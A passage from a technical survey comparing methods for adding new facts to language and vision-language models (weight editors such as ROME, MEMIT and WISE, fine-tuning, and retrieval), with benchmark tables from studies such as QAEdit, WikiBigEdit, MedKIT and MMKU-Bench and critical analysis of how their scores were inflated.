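score = ‖a(W′ − W)‖,

where a is the input to the matrix and W′ is the side memory. During training, an extra loss raises this score for injected questions and lowers it for unrelated ones. WISE saves the smallest score among the injected questions and uses the side memory for anything above it. As facts accumulate, the smallest score tends to fall, and more unrelated questions can pass the threshold.

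Facts in the side memory can still overwrite one another, so WISE divides them into groups and trains a separate copy of the side memory on each group, updating only a random subset of that copy's weights. If each subset contains 20% of the weights, any two subsets will share about 4% of all the weights. WISE then merges the copies into one. In the test where GRACE scored 0.08 on paraphrases, WISE scored 0.72. Both had perfect locality, but WISE scored lower than GRACE on the injected questions, at 0.77.

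Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, go further in separating the facts. MEMOIR adds a matrix W_m that starts with zeros, so it has no effect at first. For each fact, it then works as follows:

1. It finds the input features that respond most strongly to the prompt, after subtracting their average response to 100 unrelated prompts.
2. A fixed shuffle maps these features to other positions, so that training does not keep changing the columns for the most common features.
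3. Training changes only the columns of W_m at those positions, and MEMOIR saves the list of positions as a fingerprint of the fact.

When a question arrives, the method computes its fingerprint and finds the most similar stored one. For example, a fact might have the fingerprint {2, 5, 7, 9}. A paraphrase with {2, 5, 7, 11} shares three of the four positions, an overlap of 0.75, while an unrelated question with {1, 5, 8, 12} shares only one, an overlap of 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the paraphrase would activate the columns for that fact, and the unrelated question would go through the original layer alone. Real fingerprints are much longer.

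In MEMOIR's own tests, fingerprint overlap differed visibly between injected questions, paraphrases and unrelated questions. The method outperformed earlier editors for up to 15,000 facts injected one at a time. The threshold still has to separate paraphrases from unrelated questions, so MEMOIR's advantage depends on the fingerprint measuring similarity better than GRACE's distance does.

### Edits in the prompt

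IKE (in-context knowledge editing) puts the new fact in the prompt, along with examples of how to use such facts, and leaves the model itself unchanged. It therefore closely resembles retrieval. It also works on models whose weights the user cannot access.

When there are many facts, a system must first select the relevant one. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) retrieve it by vector search and have the model reason from it step by step. They train the model for this once, first on worked examples and then with GRPO, and need no further training when facts change. For facts in news-style text, they report 92% accuracy, about 20% above IKE.

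This approach eases the radius dilemma because the system does not use distance alone to decide whether a fact applies. If the retrieved sentence is about a different warbler, the model can ignore it. But the approach then depends on the model correctly determining when to rely on its prompt, which it often failed to do in the retrieval experiments.

### How the tests inflated the scores

Most of the success rates above come from tests that are easier than ordinary use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* introduced QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, to measure the difference. Each edit was meant to correct one of the model's wrong answers and started from a fresh copy of the model, so edits could not interfere with one another. On Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME's success rate fell from 95.5% under the usual editing test to 58.5% under ordinary question answering.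 MEMIT fell from 92.9% to 55.2%, WISE from 99.8% to 21.6%, and GRACE from 98.3% to 1.2%.

They then examined the causes by changing one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. The first row of the table is the usual editing test, and each later row keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is the fine-tuning method from the earlier comparisons.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
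|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Task instruction added before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Free generation instead of teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge instead of matching tokens | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model decides where to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

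For every method except GRACE, the largest single drop came from the last change, which removed the usual cut at the length of the correct answer. Without that cut, many edited models kept repeating the answer or added something false. One model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

GRACE lost most of its score when the prompt included an instruction. This is expected from its design, because the extra words change the vector that reaches the edited layer, moving it outside a narrow radius.

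The strict final score does not separate answers that lack the new fact from answers that contain it in an unusable form. An output that gives the right name three times fails the strict score, but cover exact match would count it as correct. The results in the last row therefore mean that a user would often get an unusable answer after a ROME edit, which the usual test would not reveal. They do not mean that nearly half of ROME's injections failed to add the fact.

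Interference between facts lowered success much further. After 1,000 one-at-a-time injections into Llama 3 8B, success under ordinary question answering was 22.9% for FT-M, 7.2% for WISE, 2.2% for GRACE, 0.1% for ROME and 0% for MEMIT. GRACE left every unrelated answer intact, but mostly because its entries rarely applied. WISE's locality on Llama-2 was only 18.4% when the model answered freely, compared with a perfect score in its original test. Even with larger batches, none of the methods that support them reached 30% success with 1,000 facts.

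Suresh and Hariharan also found a gap between probabilities and generated text when they reproduced AlphaEdit. Their edited models matched the published success rates but wrote incoherent text. They found a possible bug in the published text-generation code, and replacing that code seemed to fix the output of the unedited models but not the edited ones. They could not determine whether the remaining problem came from the code or from the editing.

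### Better target values

Work in 2026 has returned to the choice of target values, the step before the least-squares formula. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how MEMIT divides a change among layers. MEMIT optimises a target for the last edited layer and pushes every earlier layer in the direction of the remaining gap. But the layers in between transform what an earlier layer adds, so its contribution generally points in a different direction by the time it reaches the last edited layer.

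In Llama 3 8B, where MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8, a change made at layer 4 had a cosine similarity of only 0.34 with the change it produced at layer 8, where 1 would mean the same direction. If each layer had contributed equally, the gap between the intended and actual change would have shrunk to 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and finally 0% of its original size. It actually shrank to 96%, 91%, 83%, 69% and 36%, so the first two layers together closed only 9% of the gap, and more than a third remained after the last layer.

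Forward replay addresses this by optimising the target at the first edited layer instead. It then runs the model forward from that layer and uses the vectors recorded at the later layers as their targets. These targets are consistent with one another because they come from a single run of the model. The remaining gap after layer 8 was 3%, and the method required almost no extra computation.

The better targets also improved the answers. The table gives results for 2,000 facts on Llama 3 8B, scored by exact match under free generation.

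| Method | CounterFact, injected question | CounterFact, paraphrase | ZsRE, injected question | ZsRE, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 94.3% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 72.6% |
| MEMIT with forward replay | 99.8% | 61.0% | 93.0% | 84.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 89.0% | 44.4% | 77.8% | 69.4% |
| AlphaEdit with forward replay | 99.2% | 59.1% | 90.5% | 81.8% |

AlphaEdit did slightly worse than MEMIT here, with and without replay. All 2,000 facts were injected in one batch, so AlphaEdit had no earlier injections to protect. Its large advantage on Llama 3 in the original study came from injecting facts in successive batches.

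Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, address interference between the new facts. Each fact needs a residual r, the difference between its target value and the layer's current output. When the editor handles fact a alone, the update has the form Δ_a = r_a u_aᵀ, where u_a depends on the keys but not on the target. The overlap between two such updates, as the sum of the products of their matching entries, is

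⟨Δ_a, Δ_b⟩ = (r_a · r_b)(u_a · u_b).

If the residuals are at right angles, the overlap is zero. The editor computes the residuals separately, so it cannot compare them directly during optimisation. Chen and colleagues instead penalise the sum of the absolute values of each residual's entries. This pushes unimportant entries towards zero, so two residuals are less likely to have large entries in the same positions. The average size of r_a · r_b fell from 541 to 251, while the loss on the target answers hardly rose.

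The formula still allows interference, because injecting fact b changes the output for fact a's key by r_b(u_b · k_a), which can be large even when r_a and r_b are at right angles. In that case, the shift at least does not point directly against the change required for fact a. On Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty still raised MEMIT's free-generation accuracy on CounterFact from 92.3% to 99.9%. The share of unrelated prompts on which the model's top prediction stayed the same rose from 41.9% to 70.0%.

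These two studies address part of the criticism in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, since their gains hold under free generation. They share two authors, so they are not fully independent. Scoring by exact match on the answer's tokens may also miss what a model writes afterwards, which was the largest source of inflated scores for most methods in the earlier tests. Both studies injected all their facts in a single batch, so they don't show whether better targets would prevent the collapse that Yang and colleagues saw when they added facts one at a time.

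## Direct comparisons on text models

Researchers can rank these methods fairly only by giving each one the same facts and asking the same questions. A few studies have done so, and the two most thorough seem to contradict each other. In one, retrieval easily beat every other method at adding half a million facts from Wikidata. In the other, which used 283 cancer trial results, fine-tuning taught the results well and retrieval added little.

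### Retrieval against training on raw text

Ovadia and colleagues first released the best-known early comparison in December 2023. They used Mistral, Llama 2 and Orca 2, each with 7 billion parameters. They tested facts the models might already know with exam questions on subjects such as anatomy, and new facts with 910 multiple-choice questions about recent events. They cut Wikipedia articles into passages, then either trained the model on the passages with the ordinary next-token loss or stored them for vector search.

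Mistral answered 48.1% of the questions about recent events correctly without retrieval or further training. Training on the passages raised this only to 50.4%, and training on ten paraphrases of each passage raised it to 58.8%. Retrieval without further training raised it to 87.5%. Retrieval gave the highest accuracy with all three models, and training on paraphrases gave the second highest.

Ovadia and colleagues published the study at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2024. They trained only on raw text, so their result doesn't show that retrieval beats fine-tuning in general. Zhao and colleagues later found articles to be among the weakest training formats. The test also suited retrieval, because each question came from a single passage that was in the store. Yang, Song and colleagues have since added supervised fine-tuning to a similar comparison, using multi-hop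 questions.

### Half a million changes in Wikidata

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger test, WikiBigEdit. It draws on Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples, such as (Norway, capital, Oslo). The researchers compared successive snapshots from February to July 2024 and kept triples that were new or had changed. A language model turned each triple into a question and answer, producing 506,035 pairs in eight time steps of 26,790 to 121,754 pairs each.

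Some of these facts are old, because Wikidata contributors also fill old gaps. One question is about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century. A given model will therefore have learned some of the facts already, while others will be new or updated.

The benchmark includes each injected question in its original form, a reworded version, and a version in the style of a character such as a pirate or a detective. The researchers could also join about 4% of the triples into multi-hop questions.

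For retrieval, Thede and colleagues stored the question-answer pairs themselves. The system compared the vector of the test question with those of the stored questions and put the two closest pairs in the prompt. For fine-tuning, they trained rank-4 LoRA matrices for ten epochs on each time step. In a second version, called LoRA-Merge, they averaged the weights after each step:

W_merged = 0.75 W_before + 0.25 W_after

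This keeps only a quarter of the change from each step, and training on the next step starts from the merged weights.

The table averages the scores over five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and all eight time steps.

| Method | Injected question | Reworded | In a character's style | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 45.4% | 43.3% | 37.7% | 40.1% |
| LoRA | 52.8% | 47.2% | 39.2% | 36.7% |
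| LoRA-Merge | 63.3% | 58.3% | 53.2% | 47.4% |
| Retrieval | 97.1% | 84.3% | 72.6% | 48.6% |

Retrieval was far ahead on everything except multi-hop questions, where it barely beat LoRA-Merge. The average for plain LoRA is low partly because Mistral 7B's score on the injected questions fell from 48.8% to 29.2%. LoRA-Merge overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 facts.

The scores in the first row are surprisingly high, since Thede and colleagues also report that the original models had not solved about 82% of the questions. The 45.4% is therefore unlikely to be the share of fully correct answers, and the scoring probably gave credit for partly correct ones, as teacher forcing does. This makes the gains over the first row more informative than the scores themselves.

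The knowledge editors failed much earlier. When the study injected facts into Llama-2-7b one at a time, accuracy fell to nearly zero within about 250 facts with ROME, its revised version R-ROME, and MEMIT. WISE kept up with retrieval for fewer than 500 facts. Its accuracy then declined steadily, returning to the model's original level of about 50% by 10,000 facts.

The MEMIT paper had reported success with 10,000 facts injected all at once. When Thede and colleagues did the same, the model no longer collapsed, but its accuracy on the injected questions was lower than before editing. With batches of 1,000 or 5,000 facts, MEMIT injected the first batch successfully, but later batches broke the model. So in this test, MEMIT could not keep a model current at any batch size tried.

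### From the injected question to a treatment recommendation

*MedKIT* (September 2026), which shares four researchers with WikiBigEdit, measures how far an injected fact generalises beyond the question that introduced it. Its facts come from HemOnc.org, a database of cancer treatments, and each states how two treatments compared in a study. The full set has 6,196 updates from studies published between 1960 and 2026.

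The main experiment used only the 283 updates from 2025 onward, which the five models had probably not seen in training. The models had 4 or 8 billion parameters, and two were medical versions of general models. The researchers added the facts in order of publication, in 48 weekly batches, and each method carried over its additions from earlier weeks.

One fact compares observation alone with a drug combination called ITd for patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The outcome is how long patients live without their disease getting worse. The benchmark tests each such fact in five ways:

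- **Direct question:** is the first treatment superior to the second, inferior, or no different?
- **Reworded question:** the same question in other words.
- **Treatments swapped:** the same question with the order reversed, so that "superior" becomes "inferior".
- **Open comparison:** the prompt names the disease, the setting, the outcome and both treatments, and the model compares them in its own words.
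- **Treatment recommendation:** the prompt gives only the disease and the setting, and the model proposes a treatment.

The first three have fixed answers. GPT-4o rated the other two from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted each rating s to a score of 25(s − 1), from 0 to 100. Two clinicians also rated 100 of the answers. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the clinicians' average at 0.83 for comparisons and 0.64 for recommendations, about as strongly as the two clinicians' ratings correlated with each other.

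Before any injection, the models averaged 35, 41, 40, 67 and 47 on the five tests. The next table shows how many points each method added or removed, averaged over the five models. O-LoRA trains each batch in directions at right angles to those used for earlier batches, and SEEKR also retrains on some earlier facts.

| Method | Direct question | Reworded | Treatments swapped | Open comparison | Treatment recommendation |
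|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | −10.3 | −16.9 | −17.7 | −58.8 | −21.2 |
| MEMIT | +20.8 | +11.6 | −5.2 | −59.4 | −18.5 |
| WISE | +14.5 | +7.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | −1.9 |
| GRACE | +46.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| MEMOIR | +60.1 | +51.2 | +13.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| IKE | +50.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| LoRA-Merge | +51.2 | +38.6 | +20.0 | −3.1 | −0.7 |
| O-LoRA | +62.6 | +50.3 | +24.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
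| SEEKR | +64.3 | +50.9 | +27.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Retrieval with BM25 | +11.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Retrieval with vector search | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

These averages come from the study's results for each model. The study's main text gives lower figures for the three fine-tuning methods as a group (+49, +36 and +19 on the first three tests) and does not explain the difference. The twelfth method, agentic retrieval, did about as well as ordinary retrieval. The separate runs with DPO and GRPO gained less than LoRA-Merge.

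GRACE gained 46 points on the direct question but only half a point on the reworded one, probably because the rewordings again fell outside its narrow radius. MEMOIR kept most of its gain on reworded questions and did about as well on them as fine-tuning, but fine-tuning did clearly better when the treatments were swapped.

The swapped questions are easier than they look because "no difference", the label for 43% of the full benchmark, is still correct after the swap. If the 283 recent facts have a similar mix, a model that had memorised every label and ignored the order of the treatments would score about 43%. SEEKR scored about 67% and MEMOIR about 54%, so both reversed some of the comparisons correctly, though MEMOIR beat the 43% baseline by only about 11 points.

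None of the methods helped much with the two open tests. This is striking for the open comparison, which names the same treatments and tests the same fact as the direct question. The models could use the evidence when it was in the prompt, since gold context raised their scores on this test by about 20 points. Their initial average was already 67, partly because the judge gave middling marks to plausible but wrong answers, and this left limited room for improvement.

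The averages also obscure a poor result for O-LoRA, which raised the open-comparison score by 1 to 5 points for four of the models but lowered it by 21 for the medical version of Llama. MEMIT and AlphaEdit did far worse, each lowering Qwen3's score by exactly 72.6 points. The identical drops suggest that both scores fell to zero, so the edited models probably no longer wrote usable comparisons.

*MedKIT* then repeated the test on facts from WikiBigEdit, using four methods and two models, to check whether the pattern was specific to medicine. The table shows the average change in the share of outputs that contained the right answer.

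| Method | Injected question | Reworded | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | +75.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | +38.1 | +22.8 | 0.0 |
| MEMOIR | +52.2 | +38.1 | −0.8 |
| SEEKR | +41.9 | +20.2 | −1.9 |

GRACE again lost its whole gain on reworded questions, and again no method improved multi-hop answers. MEMOIR did better than SEEKR here on both the injected and the reworded questions, so fine-tuning's small advantage over MEMOIR on the cancer facts may not carry over to other subjects.

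GRACE's gain of 75.5 points also supports the suspicion about the original WikiBigEdit scores, because the two models must have averaged below 25% beforehand, far less than the 45.4% in the earlier study. Different models and a different sample of facts could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The repeat did not include retrieval. It therefore leaves open why retrieval did so well in one study and so badly in the other.

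### Two more comparisons from 2026

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared weight editing, memory editing, fine-tuning and a retrieval method called SCR, which keeps new facts as text outside the model. The models gave free-form answers, and another language model judged whether the meaning was correct.

One of the models was an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to reason step by step. After a sequence of ZsRE facts was injected with SCR, it answered 90% of both the original and the reworded questions correctly. The scores were 46% and 35% with AlphaEdit, and 38% and 3% with GRACE. ROME, WISE and the two fine-tuning methods scored between 0% and 2%. All the scores are whole percentages, so this test probably covered only about 100 facts.

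Interference between facts does not explain the whole difference. When each method added only one fact, SCR still scored 85% on the injected question and AlphaEdit 43%. AlphaEdit did better on an ordinary Llama 3.1 model, with 69.5% on injected questions and 55.5% on rewordings after the full sequence, but SCR was ahead there too. SCR also had the best results in nearly every test with ELKEN, a dataset in which each update describes a whole event.

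Ren and colleagues' study is weaker evidence against fine-tuning because it trained FT-L and AdaLoRA on one fact after another. This depth-first order left AdaLoRA below 10% in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, so AdaLoRA's score of zero in Ren and colleagues' test is not surprising.

In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) stored real events from January 2024 to October 2025, such as changes of company leadership, as short dated records. For example, successive records name Elon Musk, Bernard Arnault and Jeff Bezos as the world's richest person. Some questions require one record, while others require several, about either the same subject or different subjects. A separate group of questions covers the time before 2024, which the models should know from their original training.

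The table gives the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that match exactly. ReAct retrieval is a form of agentic retrieval, and Chronos is the researchers' own method.

| Method | One record | Several dates | Several subjects | Before 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 11.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 45.9% |
| ROME | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| MEMIT | 8.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| WISE | 11.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 46.8% |
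| LoRA | 71.2% | 4.1% | 10.2% | 35.1% |
| Retrieval | 80.3% | 39.9% | 16.9% | 10.8% |
| ReAct retrieval | 64.5% | 47.2% | 32.2% | 6.3% |
| Chronos | 92.4% | 63.8% | 61.0% | 50.5% |

LoRA came within 10 points of ordinary retrieval on questions that needed one record, but not on questions that needed records from several dates. The third column is less precise than the others because, judging by the percentages, it covers only 59 questions.

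Retrieval also reduced accuracy on questions about earlier years from 45.9% to 10.8%, although the model itself had not changed. Because the store contains only recent records, a search for the richest person in March 2014 returns people who held that position in 2024 and 2025. The model then tends to pick one of them instead of recalling the correct answer, Bill Gates.

Chronos deals with this in two ways. It ranks each record by

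score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × exp(−Δ/τ),

where Δ is the gap between the record's date and the period in the question, and τ sets how quickly older or newer records lose value. A record from within the period gets the full 1 for the exponential term, and one that lies τ outside it gets 0.37. Chronos also asks the model to write down what it remembers about the period and adds this to a timeline of the retrieved records.

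The model's written recollections matter most for old facts. When Liu and colleagues removed them, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the period before 2024 fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. Removing the date term from the ranking lowered it by only 1.8 points. A retrieval system that holds only new facts therefore needs to let the model answer questions about the past from memory.

### Why the Wikidata and cancer results differ

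These studies use document stores with very different contents. The table compares the gain on the simplest type of question with the gain from the best fine-tuning method in the same test.

| Study | What the store contains | Gain from retrieval | Gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, Mistral | The passages behind the questions | +39 | +11 |
| Thede and colleagues | The injected questions with their answers | +52 | +18 |
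| Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | Short dated records | +69 | +60 |
| *MedKIT* | Abstracts of cancer trials | +11 | +64 |

Part of the contradiction comes from the fine-tuning results. LoRA-Merge gained 18 points on half a million Wikidata facts and 51 points on 283 cancer facts. The 283 facts are easier to learn because there are fewer of them and each has only three possible labels, whereas a Wikidata answer can be any name. Fine-tuning would therefore have looked better in *MedKIT* even if retrieval had performed equally well in both comparisons.

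Retrieval had a large advantage in WikiBigEdit because the store held the exact wording of each injected question alongside its answer, so the question's vector was identical to the stored one. The closest equivalent in *MedKIT* is IKE, which looks up earlier injected facts and puts them in the prompt. IKE gained 51 points on the direct question, almost the same as retrieval's 52 in WikiBigEdit. The two studies therefore agree on that question when the stored entries are similar.

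The remaining difference is that retrieval has to find a stored question in WikiBigEdit but the right abstract in *MedKIT*. *MedKIT* attributes retrieval's poor results mainly to failed searches, since BM25 found the right abstract for only 40% of the direct questions. The number of documents cannot be the reason, because *MedKIT*'s benchmark draws on 4,098 studies, while the WikiBigEdit store grew to more than 100 times as many entries.

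The similarity between entries matters more. A Wikidata question usually contains a rare name that sets it apart, whereas cancer trials repeat the same drugs, diseases and outcomes, and the benchmark averages about 19 comparisons per disease. Abbreviations may add to the problem, because an abstract can spell out drugs that are abbreviated as "ITd" in the question.

When the researchers started with an empty store, which removed most of the competing trials, accuracy on the direct question rose. This supports the view that near-identical trials were a major obstacle. Removing them solved only part of the problem, though, because accuracy on the reworded questions stayed close to its starting level.

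IKE's results suggest the same. IKE had at most 283 facts to search, yet it lost its entire gain when the question was reworded. In WikiBigEdit, retrieval kept a gain of 41 points on reworded questions with up to half a million entries in the store. Near-identical trials cannot explain this difference. The search may have matched the phrasing shared by all the direct questions instead of the treatment names, or a fault may have affected how the reworded questions reached the search. The published results are not enough to tell which.

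Model size explains little of the difference between the studies' results. WikiBigEdit used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, barely larger than those in *MedKIT*. Within *MedKIT*, every model gained between 10 and 13 points from BM25 on the direct question, and two of the 4-billion-parameter models gained the most. In Liu and colleagues' test, the much stronger GPT-4o was only 6.4 points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary retrieval on questions that needed one record (86.7% against 80.3%).

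Model size matters more when the model directs the search. On the same questions, ReAct retrieval lowered Llama's accuracy from 80.3% to 64.5% but raised GPT-4o's from 86.7% to 93.4%. The weak result for agentic retrieval in *MedKIT* may therefore apply only to small models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much better at this kind of search.

Uneven tuning also put retrieval at a disadvantage in *MedKIT*. The paper chose settings for the editing and fine-tuning methods by testing them on updates from 2010, but fixed the number of retrieved abstracts at three to keep the prompts short and comparable. In WikiBigEdit, retrieving more entries improved accuracy on reworded questions, though its question-answer pairs take up less of the prompt than *MedKIT*'s abstracts.

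Better search alone would not have put retrieval ahead on the direct question, because even the correct abstract added only 28 points, compared with SEEKR's 64. Text that apparently stated the result plainly added 60. A developer using such small models would therefore do better to store each conclusion as a short sentence, with a link to the abstract.

The order was reversed on the open questions. Giving the model the correct abstract added 19 points on open comparisons and 40 on treatment recommendations, while fine-tuning added nothing on average to either. The gain on recommendations is hard to realise because BM25 never found the right abstract. It did find the evidence for about a third of the open comparisons, so better search could improve those answers, which none of the fine-tuning methods did.

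## Results on vision-language models

MMKU-Bench, the source of the habitat and game examples, is the largest test of these methods with pictures. It has 25,792 facts, of which about 13,500 are updated and 12,300 are unknown.

### How MMKU-Bench works

For the updated facts, Fu and colleagues took an existing set of encyclopaedic picture questions and kept those that both InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly. GPT-4o then wrote a different answer of the same type, one to five words long, and a second prompt replaced any answer that restated the original. Most of these facts concern plants, animals and buildings.

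The unknown facts are real and concern subjects that entered Wikipedia between 1 February and 1 November 2025, after the release of both models. Many are about people, films, albums or sports events.

Each test example pairs a training question reworded by GPT-4o with a different picture of the same subject. The questions say "this flower" or "this person" instead of the name, so the model has to use the picture.

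Fu and colleagues trained each model separately on the updated and the unknown facts, for six epochs with a batch size of 16. The learning rate was 0.00001 for full fine-tuning and 0.0001 for LoRA, which had rank 64 and α = 128. The three preference methods could change every weight, so full fine-tuning is the fair comparison for them. GRACE edited layer 18 and WISE layer 23.

### Accuracy on updated and unknown facts

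The table shows the results for InternVL2.5-8B. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CEM was within four points of these figures for every method.

| Method | Updated: CEM | Updated: F1 | Updated: outdated answers | Unknown: CEM | Unknown: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | – | – | 100% | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| Gold context | 67.0% | 66.3% | 6.5% | 76.0% | 86.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 35.2% | 11.2% | 5.5% | 17.4% | 14.4% |
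| LoRA | 29.5% | 9.6% | 7.7% | 12.7% | 11.9% |
| CPO | 33.4% | 10.6% | 4.0% | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| ORPO | 35.2% | 11.3% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| SimPO | 33.2% | 10.5% | 3.9% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| WISE | 6.1% | 6.7% | 39.5% | 6.5% | 13.3% |
| GRACE | 0.6% | 4.0% | 30.2% | 0.3% | 10.0% |

Gold context is far ahead, but it is only an upper limit for retrieval.

Training removed old answers much more reliably than it added new ones. After full fine-tuning, 35.2% of the outputs contained the new answer and 5.5% contained the old one, so at least 59% contained neither. The answer "South America" in the habitat example is therefore a typical error.

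The F1 scores are probably low because the outputs are long. The injected statements average about 11 words, and a model trained on them tends to answer in full sentences. If a correct output has 11 different words and the answer is two of them, precision is 2/11, recall is 1, and F1 is 4/13, or 0.31. If 35% of outputs score 0.31 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.11, almost exactly the reported figure. A model given gold context has had no such training and can answer briefly, so its F1 is much higher.

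Fu and colleagues attribute the lower gold-context score on updated facts to a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. This can only be part of the explanation, because about a third of the outputs lacked the new answer but only 6.5% of all outputs contained the old one, though a conflict could also lead the model to an answer that is neither old nor new.

Every fine-tuning and preference method did at least about twice as well on updated facts as on unknown ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model can build on what it already knows about a familiar subject. The way the facts were chosen supports this, because both models could already answer the original picture questions for the updated facts, whereas a new film or politician requires them to learn a poster or a face as well as a fact. But GPT-4o invented the answers for the updated facts, and these may be easier to guess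 than the real names and dates in the unknown ones. The comparison does not separate the two effects.

### Why GRACE and WISE score so low

MMKU-Bench tests each fact with different wording and a different picture from those used to inject it. Each change moves the question's vector, probably beyond GRACE's narrow radius, so the original model answers without the edit.

That would give GRACE the same score as the unedited model, but on unknown facts GRACE scored 0.3% and the unedited model 5.0%, so something else must have changed the outputs. GRACE may have applied entries for one subject to another, or its answers may have been generated under different settings.

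The outdated-answer rates are also hard to interpret, because the starting figure of 100% results from how Fu and colleagues selected the questions. If the questions were reworded and the pictures replaced, an unedited model would probably give the original answer less often. Its rate could be nearer to WISE's 39.5%, since WISE hardly changed the models' general performance. If so, training still removed most of the old answers, but the drop was smaller than the table suggests.

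Scale was also a problem, because each set here has more than 12,000 facts, and Fu and colleagues note that earlier studies usually stopped at 3,000 successive edits or fewer.

### The small advantage of preference methods

Compared with full fine-tuning, the preference methods lowered the outdated-answer rate by 0.7 to 1.6 points on InternVL2.5 and by 0.1 to 1.4 points on Qwen2.5-VL. ORPO gave the new answer as often as full fine-tuning on InternVL2.5, but in the other five comparisons the preference method's rate was 1.7 to 4.8 points lower.

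In Fu and colleagues' results, neither ORPO nor CPO outperformed full fine-tuning on unknown facts with both models. On InternVL2.5, ORPO scored 0.2 points higher than full fine-tuning and CPO scored 0.7 lower. On Qwen2.5-VL, CPO scored 0.3 points higher and ORPO scored 3.1 lower. The leads of 0.2 and 0.3 points could easily be noise. Fu and colleagues nevertheless claim in an appendix that ORPO and CPO gave the strongest results on unknown facts with both models, and they credit the rejected answers used in training.

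The similarity to fine-tuning is no surprise, since all three losses probably included a likelihood term.

### From pictures to text and back

Fu and colleagues also tested whether a model that learns a fact with a picture can recall it from text alone, and the reverse. They made the text version by removing the picture and naming the subject in the question. The table gives CEM after full fine-tuning.

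| Model and facts | Pictures in training and test | Pictures in training, text in test | Text in training, pictures in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5, updated | 35.2% | 19.8% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, updated | 38.4% | 19.9% | 32.2% |
| InternVL2.5, unknown | 17.4% | 13.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, unknown | 18.2% | 13.6% | 14.7% |

For updated facts, text training carried over to pictures better than picture training carried over to text. This held for both models, including with LoRA and the preference methods. This may be because the picture examples use "this flower" instead of the name *Nymphaea nouchali*, so training on them doesn't directly link the new fact to the name. Text training does, and the model can often recognise the subject in a picture and recall its name on its own, because it already knew these subjects.

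The preference methods lost more than full fine-tuning did when InternVL2.5 went from text to pictures. SimPO reached 20.2% and CPO 21.8%, against 27.6%.

After training only on text, InternVL2.5 correctly answered 11.7% of the picture questions about unknown facts, more than double its starting score, even though the training included no labelled pictures of the new subjects. Some pictures may contain readable titles, and the model may have learned to recognise some of the people before they had a Wikipedia page. It may also have guessed from the wording of the question. So part of the 17.4% in the first column may not depend on having learned the picture either. The comparison has no run with text in both training and test, which would have helped to settle this.

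Newer models still have trouble recalling facts about an item when only a picture identifies it. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) showed models a picture with every question and compared questions that name the pictured item with questions that only refer to it. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 39.7 with the name and 24.3 without it, and Gemma 3 12B scored 45.2 and 26.8.

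In MMKU-Bench's multiple-choice test, the ranking reversed, and the models did worse on updated facts than on unknown ones. Fu and colleagues give these results only as a chart. Their explanation is that the models tend to pick the old answer, which is among the options. That is plausible, and it would mean that the old fact survives training even though the models rarely give it when it isn't offered as an option. Another possible reason is that the correct option for an updated fact is invented, while the correct option for an unknown fact is true and may look more plausible than the other options.

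### Searching with a picture

MMKU-Bench includes no real search. The main source for results with real search is MMEVOKE, a benchmark from *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2025). It contains 9,422 real facts from 2024 or later, about half from CNN news stories and half from new Wikipedia entries. Each fact is injected as a picture with a summary of roughly 96 words. The test uses a different picture and a specific question, such as when the album in the image was released. To make sure the facts were new to the models, the study used two from 2023, LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat.

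The experiments tested three ways of searching the store of pictures and summaries. One compared only text, another compared only images, and the third used UniIR, a search model that represents a picture and its text together. The table shows CEM.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5, all | LLaVA-v1.5, news | LLaVA-v1.5, Wikipedia entries | Qwen-VL-Chat, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 4.9% | 7.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
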